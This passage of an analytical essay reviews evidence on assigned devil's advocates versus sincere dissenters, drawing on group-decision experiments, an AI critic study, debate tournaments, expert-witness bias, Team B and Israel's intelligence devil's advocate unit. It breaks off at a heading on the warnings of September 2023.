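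Nemeth describes two tests of this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, which began in 1998, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on how much to award the victim in a personal injury case for pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges that rose in steps of $75,000 from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Nemeth's team had chosen a case in which nearly everybody would favour a low award, and all the participants started below $150,000.

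The messages on the screen did not come from the other people at the table. The team had written them in advance, so that each participant was in effect alone with a script. On the first ballot, every participant learned that two of the others also wanted a low award. The third, person B, varied:

- In some groups, B agreed with everyone else.
- In others, B wanted a high award and apparently meant it.
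- In the rest, B argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. Nobody knew what B really thought.

B used the same arguments in both dissenting versions. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts and separated the participants' own ideas from paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments. They also noted whether each person's thoughts favoured their own position or covered both sides.

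People who faced the apparently sincere dissenter produced the most ideas of their own, and their thoughts covered both sides of the case. People who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of the low award they had started with. Nemeth's account gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

Nemeth concluded that a devil's advocate has the opposite of its intended effect, helping people convince themselves that they were right all along. That conclusion goes further than the reported comparison, which is between a devil's advocate and a sincere dissenter. Showing that a devil's advocate makes people more one-sided would require a comparison with people who heard no dissent, who may have been just as one-sided. An assigned critic could easily be worse than a sincere one but still better than none, which would also fit the management experiments.

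Participants in the first experiment did not know what the devil's advocate believed, and may have suspected that the advocate held no view at all. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, addressed this problem by using three kinds of devil's advocate. The groups discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds, and the dissenter was an accomplice who typed the same scripted comments in all four versions of the experiment.

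| Version | Had the experimenter asked her to object? | What the group knew about her own view |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic dissenter | No | She believed what she argued |
| Devil's advocate 1 | Yes | Nothing |
| Devil's advocate 2 | Yes | She agreed with the majority |
| Devil's advocate 3 | Yes | She believed what she argued |

This time, the participants wrote down as many solutions as they could, and the researchers scored both the number and the quality. Participants who faced the authentic dissenter had better results than those who faced any of the three devil's advocates. Results did not differ among the three devil's advocate conditions on any measure, although almost everyone had expected the advocate's real opinion to matter.

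The most informative comparison is between the authentic dissenter in the first row and the devil's advocate in the last. Both women believed what they argued, the group knew it, and they typed the same words. The only difference was that an experimenter had asked the devil's advocate to do it, and this was enough to remove the benefit. So the experiment doesn't show that sincerity makes a critic effective.

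Nemeth's explanations partly reflect this. One is that someone playing a part shows no courage, since the experimenter has given permission to object. Another is that people don't bother to argue with someone who is acting, because they can't expect to change that person's mind. But in an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth attributed the effect to the dissenter's belief and compared the challenge to "a smack on the head". Yet the group knew that the third devil's advocate also held the belief, and this made no difference.

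If the result is right, a manager who learns that a colleague disagrees with a plan should ask the others to hear the colleague out as someone who disagrees, rather than appoint that colleague devil's advocate.

### What a script leaves out

Nemeth had a good reason to script the dissenters. If each had spoken freely, the sincere ones might have argued better, and nobody could have told whether listeners were responding to the person or to the argument. But because the sincere critic and the devil's advocate read out the same sentences, they raise the same flaws and the same false alarms. The experiments therefore measure only how an audience responds to a critic, and can't show which kind of critic finds more real flaws, which is what an organisation most wants to know.

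Suppose a plan has ten flaws and a critic points out four of them. If the critic also prompts the listeners to find 30% of the other six, the group ends up knowing of 5.8 flaws on average. If the listeners regard the critic as an actor and find only 10% of the rest, the average is 4.6. Nemeth's experiments could detect this kind of gap. But a devil's advocate who had studied the plan for a week and found six flaws would bring the total to 6.4, even if the listeners found only 10% of the rest. Experiments that script the critic's arguments can't show whether real devil's advocates prepare better or worse than real dissenters.

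Nemeth seems to accept that preparation can make up for a lack of conviction. In the interview with Schlitz, Nemeth praised the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After its staff choose a stock, they spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and then answer questions about it. Nemeth called this about as close as one could get to authentic dissent without an actual dissenter. The staff are assigned to criticize their own decision and, unlike the accomplice in the experiment, have to find the objections themselves.

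The outcomes Nemeth's team measured are also weak evidence of good decisions. There is no correct award for pain and suffering, so it's hard to tell whether people who considered both sides were closer to the truth. If the majority is right, more balanced thinking could make the decision worse. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues make a similar point about creativity, asking whether more creative solutions are necessarily better.

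### Minorities who made their own case

Stefan Schulz-Hardt and other German psychologists worked with people who really disagreed instead of people following a script. They began with people's tendency to look for information that supports what they already prefer, which can ruin a decision before anybody criticises it. In *Biased information search in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues found that groups do this too, and that the bias is stronger when more members favoured the same option before they met. They saw the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with managers.

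*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested two possible remedies, a real dissenter and an appointed one, on 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. The researchers first found out which option each person preferred, then formed 67 groups of three. In some groups all three members agreed, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each type used the devil's advocate technique and others did not. Each of the four combinations would have had about 17 groups if the researchers divided them evenly.

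Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking one-sided information. Lower confidence seems to explain much of the effect. A group that learns one of its members prefers another option becomes less sure of itself, and so more willing to look at evidence against its favourite. The finding agrees with Nemeth's, but the conditions were more natural, since the dissenting minorities chose their own words and the participants worked in real organisations.

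A group considering a merger is more likely to discover what is wrong with it after reading the opponents' reports than after reading only the supporters'. But Schulz-Hardt's team measured which reports the groups wanted to read, and a group can read a critical report without taking in its criticisms.

*Escalation of commitment* is the tendency to stick with a losing course of action, or even to put more into it, as when a company keeps funding a product that nobody buys. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied it in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*. They asked people how they would divide money between two alternatives, and used the answers to form groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed. They again assigned a devil's advocate in some of the groups. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in the groups that had both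 real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

So the two kinds of critic may work better together than either does alone. This seems to conflict with Nemeth's second experiment, in which giving the devil's advocate's role to a sincere dissenter eliminated the benefit. But the role may have had different effects in the two studies. When Nemeth's accomplice took it on, she lost the standing of someone who had volunteered her objections. In a group of three people talking freely, the role can also set aside time for objections, so that a minority member doesn't have to interrupt to be heard. The two teams measured different outcomes as well, and a group that generates few new solutions might still learn to stop wasting money.

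Less escalation is not always better, and Greitemeyer's team discuss whether the escalation was rational. Some failing projects recover with more money. A critic who always stopped failing projects would sometimes be wrong, but would still appear successful on a measure of escalation.

### Did the minority know something?

Real dissenters usually have reasons for disagreeing, which may include facts that the others don't have. So when a real minority does better than a devil's advocate, the cause might be the minority's sincerity or its information. Nemeth avoided this problem by giving everyone the same script, but the experiments with real minorities still have it.

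Psychologists study the effect of information with puzzles called *hidden profiles*, in which a group has all the facts it needs but no member has enough of them. Suppose three managers must choose between two job candidates. A has six strengths and B has four. All three managers know B's four strengths, but each knows only two of A's, with no overlap, so each prefers B. They can discover that A is better only by pooling what they know.

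Groups are bad at pooling facts that are scattered among their members. When Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option when everyone had all the facts, but 18% did when the facts were scattered. Disagreement didn't help, though Stasser and Titus had expected it to, since people who disagree should have more reason to share what they know. Groups whose information split them into two camps chose the best option 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose information led all members to favor the same wrong option.

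A later experiment, by Brodbeck and others in 2002, seemed to support the idea, but its result has another possible explanation. Groups of three in which everyone preferred a different option found the right answer 50% of the time, compared with 5% for groups split two to one and none for groups that agreed. There were only three options, so every group with three different preferences included a member who had already picked the right one. These groups may have succeeded simply because that member knew the answer and persuaded the others.

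Schulz-Hardt and colleagues designed their 2006 experiment to remove this explanation. They gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with four candidates, one of them the best and the other three equally attractive. With three wrong candidates to choose from, all three members could disagree with one another and all be wrong. Groups whose members agreed on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed did significantly better, even when no member had started with the right candidate, and better still when one had. It made no difference whether one person disagreed with two others or all three disagreed with one another.

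Because the researchers had a correct answer to check against, this is good evidence for Nemeth's argument that a dissenter can help without being right. It also shows that being right helps. Most of the benefit of disagreement came from more intense discussion, and a smaller part from less biased discussion. A group that already agrees can decide without saying much, but disagreement makes people give their reasons, and the missing facts come out as they do.

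Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people in a discussion bring up and repeat information more often when it supports what they already prefer. A sincere critic may therefore share evidence selectively, even when their objections improve the group's thinking.

If more intense discussion is what helps, an assigned critic could supply some of it. Roberto (2012) reports an experiment, conducted with Brian Waddell and Sukki Yoon, that used one of Stasser's murder mysteries, in which each group member held different clues. In some groups, the researchers asked one member to act as devil's advocate by questioning assumptions, probing others' reasoning and encouraging them to think differently. These groups did much better than groups without one. The critic had no special knowledge of the murderer and no prior disagreement with the others. The job was to get the others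 to say what they knew, and an appointee seems to be good enough for that. Perhaps a chairperson who just asked each member for clues would have done equally well.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of sincerity. The 2006 experiment included only real dissenters, and Roberto's included only devil's advocates. To separate sincerity from information, a researcher would have to give assigned and sincere critics the same private facts in some groups and no private facts in others, and let all of them argue in their own words. If the sincere critics still did better with the same facts, something about their conviction would have to explain it. If their advantage disappeared, organisations could worry less about whether critics are sincere and more about how well informed they are.

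### AI devil's advocates in human groups

A human devil's advocate also takes a social risk, because colleagues may resent even objections they asked for. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, gave the job to an AI model, which has no career or friendships in the group to protect. They were particularly interested in junior members who disagree with their seniors but keep quiet.

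The experiment had 48 participants in South Korea, in 12 groups of four. The researchers randomly made three people in each group seniors and one a junior. They told the seniors they would each receive a gift card for 20,000 won, and the junior one for 15,000. After the discussion, the seniors would meet privately, assess how cooperative the junior had been, and decide whether to award the junior the other 5,000 won (a few dollars). In the end, everyone received 20,000 won.

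Each group discussed two business decisions in an online chat, spending 20 minutes on which employee to promote and 20 minutes on which company to choose as a partner. Each decision had a safe option, an ambitious one and a compromise. The seniors were told that they needed to keep the organisation stable, while the junior was told that they needed to prove themselves with an ambitious choice. The junior was therefore likely to disagree with the three seniors, who controlled part of the reward.

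In one of the two discussions, the group also had an AI devil's advocate, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. After about every eight messages, it summarised the group's emerging opinion and wrote an argument against it, politely and often as a question. A further check stopped it from repeating itself. For example, if the seniors were starting to favour a candidate because of experience and reputation, it would ask them to reconsider.

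Participants were significantly more satisfied with both the discussion and the decision when the AI was there, and the improvement was most noticeable among the juniors. Without the AI, juniors felt less safe speaking up than seniors did and rated the process and the outcome lower. Juniors felt safer when it was there, and the gaps in satisfaction narrowed, while seniors' ratings of how safe they felt hardly changed. Mental workload rose slightly, but not significantly.

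These results are encouraging, but the experiment had only 12 juniors, and all of the measures above are the participants' own ratings. People can enjoy a discussion that ends in a bad choice, and neither business decision had a correct answer. The juniors are also hard to classify as sincere critics, because Lee's team deliberately avoided telling them to play a character but did give them a reason to want the ambitious option. No group had a human devil's advocate, so we can't tell whether it helped that the critic was an AI or only that somebody other than the junior was objecting.

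The AI was openly an assigned critic, so from Nemeth's results we would expect the seniors to give its arguments little thought. It could still have helped the juniors, because a junior who disagreed with the majority was no longer alone once the AI had questioned the majority's choice. Greitemeyer's groups fit this pattern, because escalation fell where a devil's advocate joined an existing disagreement. An assigned critic may be most useful when a group member already disagrees but would otherwise say nothing.

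## Debaters and expert witnesses given a side to argue

The devil's advocates in Nemeth's experiments typed from a script, and nobody asked whether making the case had changed their own minds. Someone who spends a week building the case against a merger may end up opposing it, and the organisation that assigned the critic would then have something close to a sincere one. Student debaters and expert witnesses are good subjects for testing this because researchers can compare the beliefs of people randomly assigned opposite sides. The studies mainly measured that shift in belief. Some also counted arguments, but none checked how many were correct.

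### Debaters who draw a side by lot

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, two in person and two online. In each debate, two teams of two people argued for a motion and two teams argued against it. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. They knew the organisers assigned sides at random, so they had no reason to treat their assignment as evidence of which side was right.

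The debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, again just before each debate, and again just after it. The researchers used three measures:

- **Facts.** How likely is it that a certain statement is true? Each statement would help one side. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area.
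- **Confidence.** How likely is it that the supporting side will win most of the other debates on this motion? The question left out the debater's own debate, so that faith in one's own speaking would not count.
- **Charity.** How should the researchers divide up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion? There were nine possible splits.

For the first two, accuracy improved the debater's chance of winning a cash prize. The chance was 1 − (*R* − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the debater gave and *R* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. A debater who said 80% would have a 96% chance of the prize if the statement was true and a 36% chance if it was false. Under this rule, debaters maximize their expected chance of winning by reporting what they really believe.

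At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, the debaters who would later support a motion and those who would oppose it barely differed in their beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two groups' beliefs differed clearly.

| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Facts (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence (percentage points) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
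| Charity (steps between splits) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Of the six figures, only the gap in charitable giving before the debate is not statistically significant. The rise in confidence is smaller than it looks, because the researchers asked that question again after the debate only at the online competitions, where the gap was already 6.9 points before the debate.

Arguing for an hour did not reverse any of the shifts. The gap in facts narrowed by about two points and the other two gaps widened slightly, but no change was significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the facts gap runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 1.7, so the debate could still have had a moderate effect.

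The debaters had been listening to each other, since the average number of arguments they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5 at the online competitions. But their views didn't move much towards that side. The shift towards their assigned side also outlasted the debate. The online appendix to *Self-Persuasion* (2022) reports a gap of 4.1 points on factual questions on the second day, by which time most of the debaters had argued about something else.

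### How much conviction an assignment creates

At the online competitions, Schwardmann's team randomly set the prize for accuracy at 5 or 50 euros. If debaters were still just arguing their assigned side when they reported their views, a larger prize should have brought out their real opinions. The larger prize did not shrink the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence was 5.0 points with the large prize and 9.0 with the small one, but that difference could be due to chance.

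Debaters with more than the median years of debating experience had a facts gap of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the rest, but they were just as prone to overrate their side's chances. The competitions' adjudicators, most of whom were experienced debaters themselves, predicted the confidence gap almost exactly and overestimated the facts gap.

So assignment creates some conviction, but not much. The 7.2 points is the gap between two opposed groups, so if both moved equally, each moved less than four points from where it would otherwise have been. A devil's advocate who initially gave a plan an 80% chance of success would, after a shift of that size, give it about 76%. They would still expect the plan to succeed, whereas a sincere critic might have put the chance at 30%.

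The shift could be larger in other settings. The debaters prepared for 15 minutes, and a critic who works on a case for months has more time to be persuaded by it. The effect averaged 0.87 standard deviations in earlier laboratory studies that Schwardmann's team reviewed, about five times the average across the team's own three measures. The team suspects that the earlier effects were larger because journals favoured striking results and experimenters chose topics that left people plenty of room to fool themselves. The effect also varied a lot between motions. The shift in factual beliefs was more than three times the average for a motion on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism.

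The competitions also offer a rare test of whether believing a case helps someone argue it. The organisers drew sides by lot, so some debaters got the side that their answers at the start of the tournament had favoured. Adjudicators gave these debaters slightly higher scores, but the evidence is weak (p is about 0.1). The scores measure how good the speeches seemed to the adjudicators, so a debater could earn a high score with a persuasive argument that was wrong.

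### Experts and the side that hires them

A debater's job is to argue one side, but expert witnesses are supposed to give the court an honest opinion, whoever pays them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) used an elaborate deception to test whether they do.

Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two methods of assessing offenders, on condition that they returned about three weeks later to do paid work. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people took the training and 108 returned. Each then met a lawyer for about 15 minutes. The lawyer told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence, and talked about the case from that side's point of view. The experts then scored sex offenders whom they believed the state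 wanted to detain after their sentences ended. Everyone got the same files, which came from old cases, and only four people guessed that the situation wasn't real.

Experts using one method, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), judge traits such as lack of remorse and give a score from 0 to 40. The other method, the Static-99R, mostly adds up points for recorded facts such as previous convictions.

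The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher PCL-R scores in all three main cases, by about three points on average. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) puts the significant effects at 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations. At the top of that range, about 80% of the prosecution's experts would score an offender higher than the average defence expert. On the Static-99R the effects were only 0.14 to 0.42 and not statistically significant. Palo Alto University attributes the difference to the Static-99R being more structured and leaving less to the expert's judgement.

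Murrie's team also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial would. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Marcus Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce a gap like that in fewer than 3% of pairs. But the hiring side does not explain all of the excess. If the differences follow a bell curve with an average of three points, the prosecution's score would still be more than six points higher in about 13% of pairs if the average were zero and the spread stayed the same. These experts seem to have disagreed more than the usual error rates would suggest, even apart from any effect of the hiring side.

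The experiment had no group working for a neutral party, so it can't show whether one side's experts shifted further than the other's. It also can't separate the effect of being hired from the effect of the lawyer's talk. Real experts experience both, usually with much more than 15 minutes of contact with the lawyer.

When the researchers later sent the experts their scores, most thought other experts were the biased ones. Public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones, but neither experience nor specialty predicted the scores.

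In real trials, experts can also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists which parties they would work for in a death penalty case. Most (68%) would work for anyone, but 18 would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, and not for the prosecution. These 18 were more strongly opposed to the death penalty than those who would work for anyone. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. Some defence experts are therefore sincere critics before they are hired, and being hired may push them further. This may partly explain why the gap was larger in an earlier study of 23 real trials in Texas, where Short puts it at 1.03 standard deviations. But the lawyers in those trials could also choose their experts and decide what to show them.

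Later experiments have produced weaker or inconsistent results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, describe two previous studies that used the same case materials and the same letters from lawyers. Only one of the studies succeeded in biasing its readers. In their own experiment, 159 psychologists and psychology students assessed a child's allegation of sexual abuse for the defence, for the child's lawyer or for the court. The three groups' ratings of the allegation did not differ significantly. Those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the child's account than those working for the child's lawyer, but the difference was small and only just significant (p = 0.047).

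Attempts to prevent the drift have mostly failed. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants use a method from intelligence analysis, listing several explanations and marking which evidence contradicted each one. It made no significant difference. Short reminded some participants that an expert's duty is to be impartial, and that didn't reduce the bias either, but the experiment had only 38 people and could have missed a small or moderate effect.

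### Finding an objection and looking for one

Even if a critic's beliefs barely change, assigning the critic a side to argue might still be useful. That depends on whether people can think of good objections to something they believe.

In the early 1980s, the psychologist David Perkins began asking people to write down their thoughts on current issues that had reasonable arguments on both sides. He urged them to be thorough, but most wrote little and neglected the side they disagreed with. In *Learning to reason* (2019), a report on later experiments, Perkins recalls that each extra year of education added only about a tenth of a line of argument.

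This could mean that people don't know the objections, or that they know them but don't look for them. Perkins tested which by pressing people to develop their arguments further, using prompts that contained no information about the issue. People produced far more than they had on their own, so the extra material must have come from things they already knew or could work out.

Perkins also designed a course of 16 lessons for high school students, with exercises in arguing against their own position. The course had a particularly large effect on how much attention they paid to the other side, although only 37 students took it. Wolfe and Britt (2008), in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, summarise earlier work by Perkins in which more intelligent people gave more arguments for their own side but hardly any more for the other. Intelligent people seem to use their ability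 on the side they already favour unless somebody asks them to do otherwise.

Assigning people a side is one way to ask them for arguments, but it can also bias their search toward that side. Schwardmann's debaters had good reason to prepare for their opponents' arguments, yet on average they listed almost one more argument for their own side than for the other.

Wolfe and Britt studied the stage at which writers drop the other side's arguments. They told 86 students to write an essay for or against requiring everyone at their university to study mathematics for two years, which hardly any students wanted. Some were told to research both sides, while others could read as much or as little as they liked. The first group used more material from the other side. Students' notes predicted how one-sided their essays would be, but the pages they chose to read did not. Some students had evidently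 read the other side's arguments and not thought them worth writing down.

Asking people for arguments against their own position doesn't entirely remove the imbalance. In *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task* (Toplak and Stanovich, 2003), 112 students gave arguments for and against their own position on three issues, and they still gave more for it. A longer list of objections also may not change the writer's verdict. In an earlier study that Otzipka and Volbert describe, telling people to consider the evidence both for and against a witness's statement did not stop them from favouring the side that had hired them.

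These findings are fairly encouraging for an organisation that wants to test a plan with assigned critics. Its staff probably know of objections they have never voiced because nobody has asked. The studies don't show whether a sincere critic would find more. A sincere critic may know facts that the staff don't, and prompting the staff won't supply those.

The small amount of conviction that comes with an assignment could help or hurt. A critic who has started to believe the objections has a reason to keep searching after finding the obvious ones, but may also stop noticing when an objection is weak. Schwardmann's debaters rated more of their own side's arguments as "very strong", although their sides had been assigned at random. Any such conviction may also make no difference to the audience, since in Nemeth's experiment a devil's advocate did no better when the group knew that she believed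 her case.

An organisation would be sensible to have an assigned critic collect the objections and someone else decide which are serious. If it also wants the critic's own opinion of the plan, it should ask before assigning the role.

### Do opposed advocates cancel out?

Courts tolerate one-sided experts partly because each side can hire one. If the prosecution's expert scores an offender three points too high and the defence's scores him three points too low, a judge who takes the average gets the right answer. Two advocates might do better than one neutral expert, because each has a reason to search for what the other would rather leave out. *Natural born arguers* summarises a theory that supports this view, which holds that human reasoning is mainly for arguing, and that argument is a cooperative activity in which people have to listen to one another and be ready to change their minds.

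The debaters listened, but their views did not converge, so the judge has to cancel out their opposing biases. The debating data are encouraging on this point. Adjudicators at the online competitions answered the same factual questions without having a side to defend. On a scale where higher numbers favour the motion, they averaged 54.6. The two sides averaged 51.5 and 60.5, with a midpoint of 56.0, only 1.4 points from the adjudicators' average.

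The adjudicators were neutral, but they were not well informed. Their answers gave them a 69% chance of winning the prize, compared with about 65% for the debaters. Answering 50% to every question would have given them a 75% chance.

Otzipka and Volbert's experiment also had a neutral group, the participants who worked for the court. Among those using the standard method, the defence's experts gave an average credibility rating of 21.5 out of 100, and those hired by the child's lawyer gave 27.6. The court's experts averaged 24.2, close to the midpoint of 24.6. With the method from intelligence analysis, the court's experts averaged 31.6 and the midpoint was 22.9, but the groups were small and this difference could be due to chance.

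All three groups, though, mostly picked out evidence against the child's account. They may have been right to do so, since German experts have to rule out other explanations before they call an allegation credible. But if it was a mistake, hearing both sides would not correct it, because both sides would make it.

*When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) suggests that this can happen in real cases. Two independent raters rescored the PCL-R for 44 offenders on whom the state's and the defence's experts had given opposing scores. The raters agreed closely with each other, with a coefficient of 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement), but much less with the state's experts (0.29) or the defence's (0.14). Their scores were significantly higher than the experts' scores, rather than halfway between the two sides. Because the defence's experts generally gave the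 lower scores, averaging their scores with the state's would have taken the court further from the raters' scores than using the state's alone.

The raters may not have been right either. They worked only from files, while experts in real cases can often interview the offender, and two people who make the same mistake will still agree with each other. But the study does undermine the assumption that a neutral expert's view would fall midway between those of the two sides' experts.

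A court also can't average the experts' scores when the decision is yes or no. Pacific Standard describes a PCL-R score of 30 as the usual threshold for danger. If one expert gives a score of 33 and the other gives 27, the court has to decide whom to believe, and it might not treat them equally. Other research by Murrie and Boccaccini suggests that jurors in these cases doubt the defence's experts more than the state's.

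Sometimes there is no second expert. Rufino's team compared their 44 disputed cases with another 44 in which only the state's expert had reported a score. A judge who hears from only one expert may not make up for the absence of the other. In a 2015 survey that Short describes, 75 Canadian judges read partial court transcripts with an expert's risk assessment, and 77% relied on it heavily and accepted all of it.

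## Intelligence agencies: Team B and Israel's devil's advocate unit

Intelligence agencies have tried both sincere and assigned critics. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outsiders, known as Team B, write a rival estimate of the Soviet Union. The panel's members already believed that the CIA understated the Soviet threat. After missing the signs of war in 1973, Israel's military intelligence set up a permanent office to argue against the prevailing assessment, whatever its staff believed.

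Later events and opened archives showed who had been right about some things, so we can roughly judge Team B's precision, meaning the share of its criticisms that were correct. The Israeli case is mostly evidence about whether anyone listened to the critics. Neither arrangement was an experiment, and nobody can count every flaw the critics missed.

### Outsiders who already disagreed

Each year the American intelligence agencies agreed on a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, asked for a competing assessment. William Colby, then head of the CIA, refused. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes his reply that it was hard to see how a temporary group could be more thorough than the intelligence community. The board asked again after George H. W. Bush replaced Colby in 1976. Bush's senior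 analysts opposed the idea, but he checked with the White House and approved it by 26 May, according to Fandom's *Team B*.

Sixteen outside experts, in three teams, got access to the highly classified data behind the official estimate. One team studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third Soviet strategy and objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the third team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. *Recommendations of Team "B"*, by Pipes, Van Cleave and colleagues, lists General Daniel Graham as another member and Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz among the advisers.

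The panel's report, which the CIA later declassified as *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), says the organisers chose analysts known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, a hostile account, describes the members as "all hard-liners" and the exercise as an attempt to end détente and arms control.

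### How the panel's claims held up

Pipes's team argued that the CIA had misunderstood Soviet motives. It said the agency's analysts counted missiles and assumed that Soviet leaders, like American ones, wanted them mainly to deter an attack, an error it called mirror-imaging. The team believed the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the report and praises it, lists other faults the team found, such as giving way to political pressure and looking at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation.

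Later evidence supports part of this. As the Soviet Union was collapsing, a Pentagon contractor called BDM interviewed former senior Soviet officers and defence specialists. By History News Network's account, the interviews showed that Soviet leaders knew a nuclear war would be a catastrophe but still supported preparations to fight one. So the panel was right that Soviet planning went beyond deterrence, but wrong to infer that the leaders expected to win. (The interviewees may also have wanted to make their old superiors sound sensible.)

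The panel did worse at forecasting. It described the Soviet economy as large and expanding, when growth was already slowing, and expected a very rapid military build-up. It thought the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had 235.

Some of Team B's reasoning was unfalsifiable. The panel knew that the Soviet navy had spent heavily on ways to find submarines without sound, and that American intelligence had not seen a working system. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one undetected. If failing to find a system counts as a sign that one is hidden, no observation could have changed the panel's mind.

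The scholar Raymond Garthoff, whom *Team B* quotes, concluded from the declassified records that "virtually all" of the panel's criticisms were wrong. On several important points, the panel had "corrected" official estimates that did not need correcting. Garthoff had worked on such estimates at the CIA, so he was not a neutral judge either, but the evidence from the economic and bomber forecasts doesn't depend on his opinion.

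Hardly any of this was knowable at the time, because the Soviet archives were closed and the panel's forecasts ran well into the 1980s. Readers could, however, judge the panel's methods. A draft official memo of February 1977, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, considered whether to revere the report, discard it or treat it as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction".

### Choosing critics for their conclusion

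The board reasonably looked for people who disbelieved the CIA's estimate of Soviet strength, since every sincere critic disbelieves the conclusion being criticized. But everyone it chose thought the estimate was too low, and nobody appointed a panel of people who thought it was too high.

Such a panel might have been more useful. In the 1960s the CIA had predicted fewer missiles than the Soviet Union went on to build, so the suspicion of underestimates had some basis. But a CIA review in 1989 found that the agency had substantially overestimated the threat in every year from 1974 to 1986, so it was already doing so when the board found critics to correct underestimates.

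The selection also made the panel's agreement uninformative. If ten randomly chosen experts all think an estimate is too low, that is strong evidence. But experts chosen because they think so are certain to agree, so readers can learn something new only from their arguments.

The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the episode in 1978 and complained that the panel had spent much of its effort attacking much earlier estimates, although the agreement was for it to write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. Errors in the old estimates were easier to find than errors in a current forecast, because events had already exposed them. Finding them is therefore weak evidence of what share of the 1976 estimate's flaws the panel caught.

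People still listened to Team B. Someone leaked details to the press in what the committee called a garbled and one-sided form. Militarist Monitor credits the reports with laying the intellectual foundation for the American arms build-up that followed. The official estimate had no comparable publicity because it was classified and could hardly be defended in the newspapers.

### Israel's permanent devil's advocate

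Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur in October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had a copy of the Egyptian war plan but believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli air bases. *Between Two Failures*, written in Hebrew by the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph, compares this failure with the one fifty years later.

Israel had sincere critics in 1973. Albert Sudai, who ran the political section of the Egyptian branch, spent the last week before the war warning at every meeting he could that it was coming. The commander of the signals intelligence unit also thought war was close. But the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, told the cabinet flatly there would be no war and did not mention that his own staff disagreed.

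Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas* reports that military intelligence set up the Control Department in 1974, after a commission of inquiry, to check and contradict the other branches' assessments. Israelis call it *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is true". Yossi Kuperwasser, who once headed the research division that the department checked, wrote in 2007 that its staff were experienced officers whom the analysts respected. Their memos went directly to the head of military intelligence and all the main decision-makers, and could cover dangers that nobody else considered likely. On paper, the department had the advantages that Sudai had lacked.

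Kuperwasser describes a second safeguard for sincere critics in *The "Perfect Storm" That Led to the Intelligence Failure of 7 October*, also in Hebrew. Anyone in military intelligence who disagreed with the official assessment had a duty to circulate a document called a "different opinion", but people hardly ever did.

The department lost influence as well. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* reports that the department had shrunk to "only a handful of staff". *Devil's Advocate*, a history by Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023), quotes Colonel Shlomo Kashi, who recalled that opponents in meetings attacked the department's case as conjecture. Kashi thought the department was much better at analysing than at persuading.

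Sternberg and his co-authors argue that how often the department has been right is the wrong test of it. They say its job is to point out exceptions, and that if such a small office were usually right, the army should replace the whole research division with it. That is a fair reason not to expect a devil's advocate to be right most of the time, but it leaves the army no way to tell a good one from a useless one. The army could at least record each objection and check later whether it concerned something the main assessment had missed.

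### The warnings of September 2023

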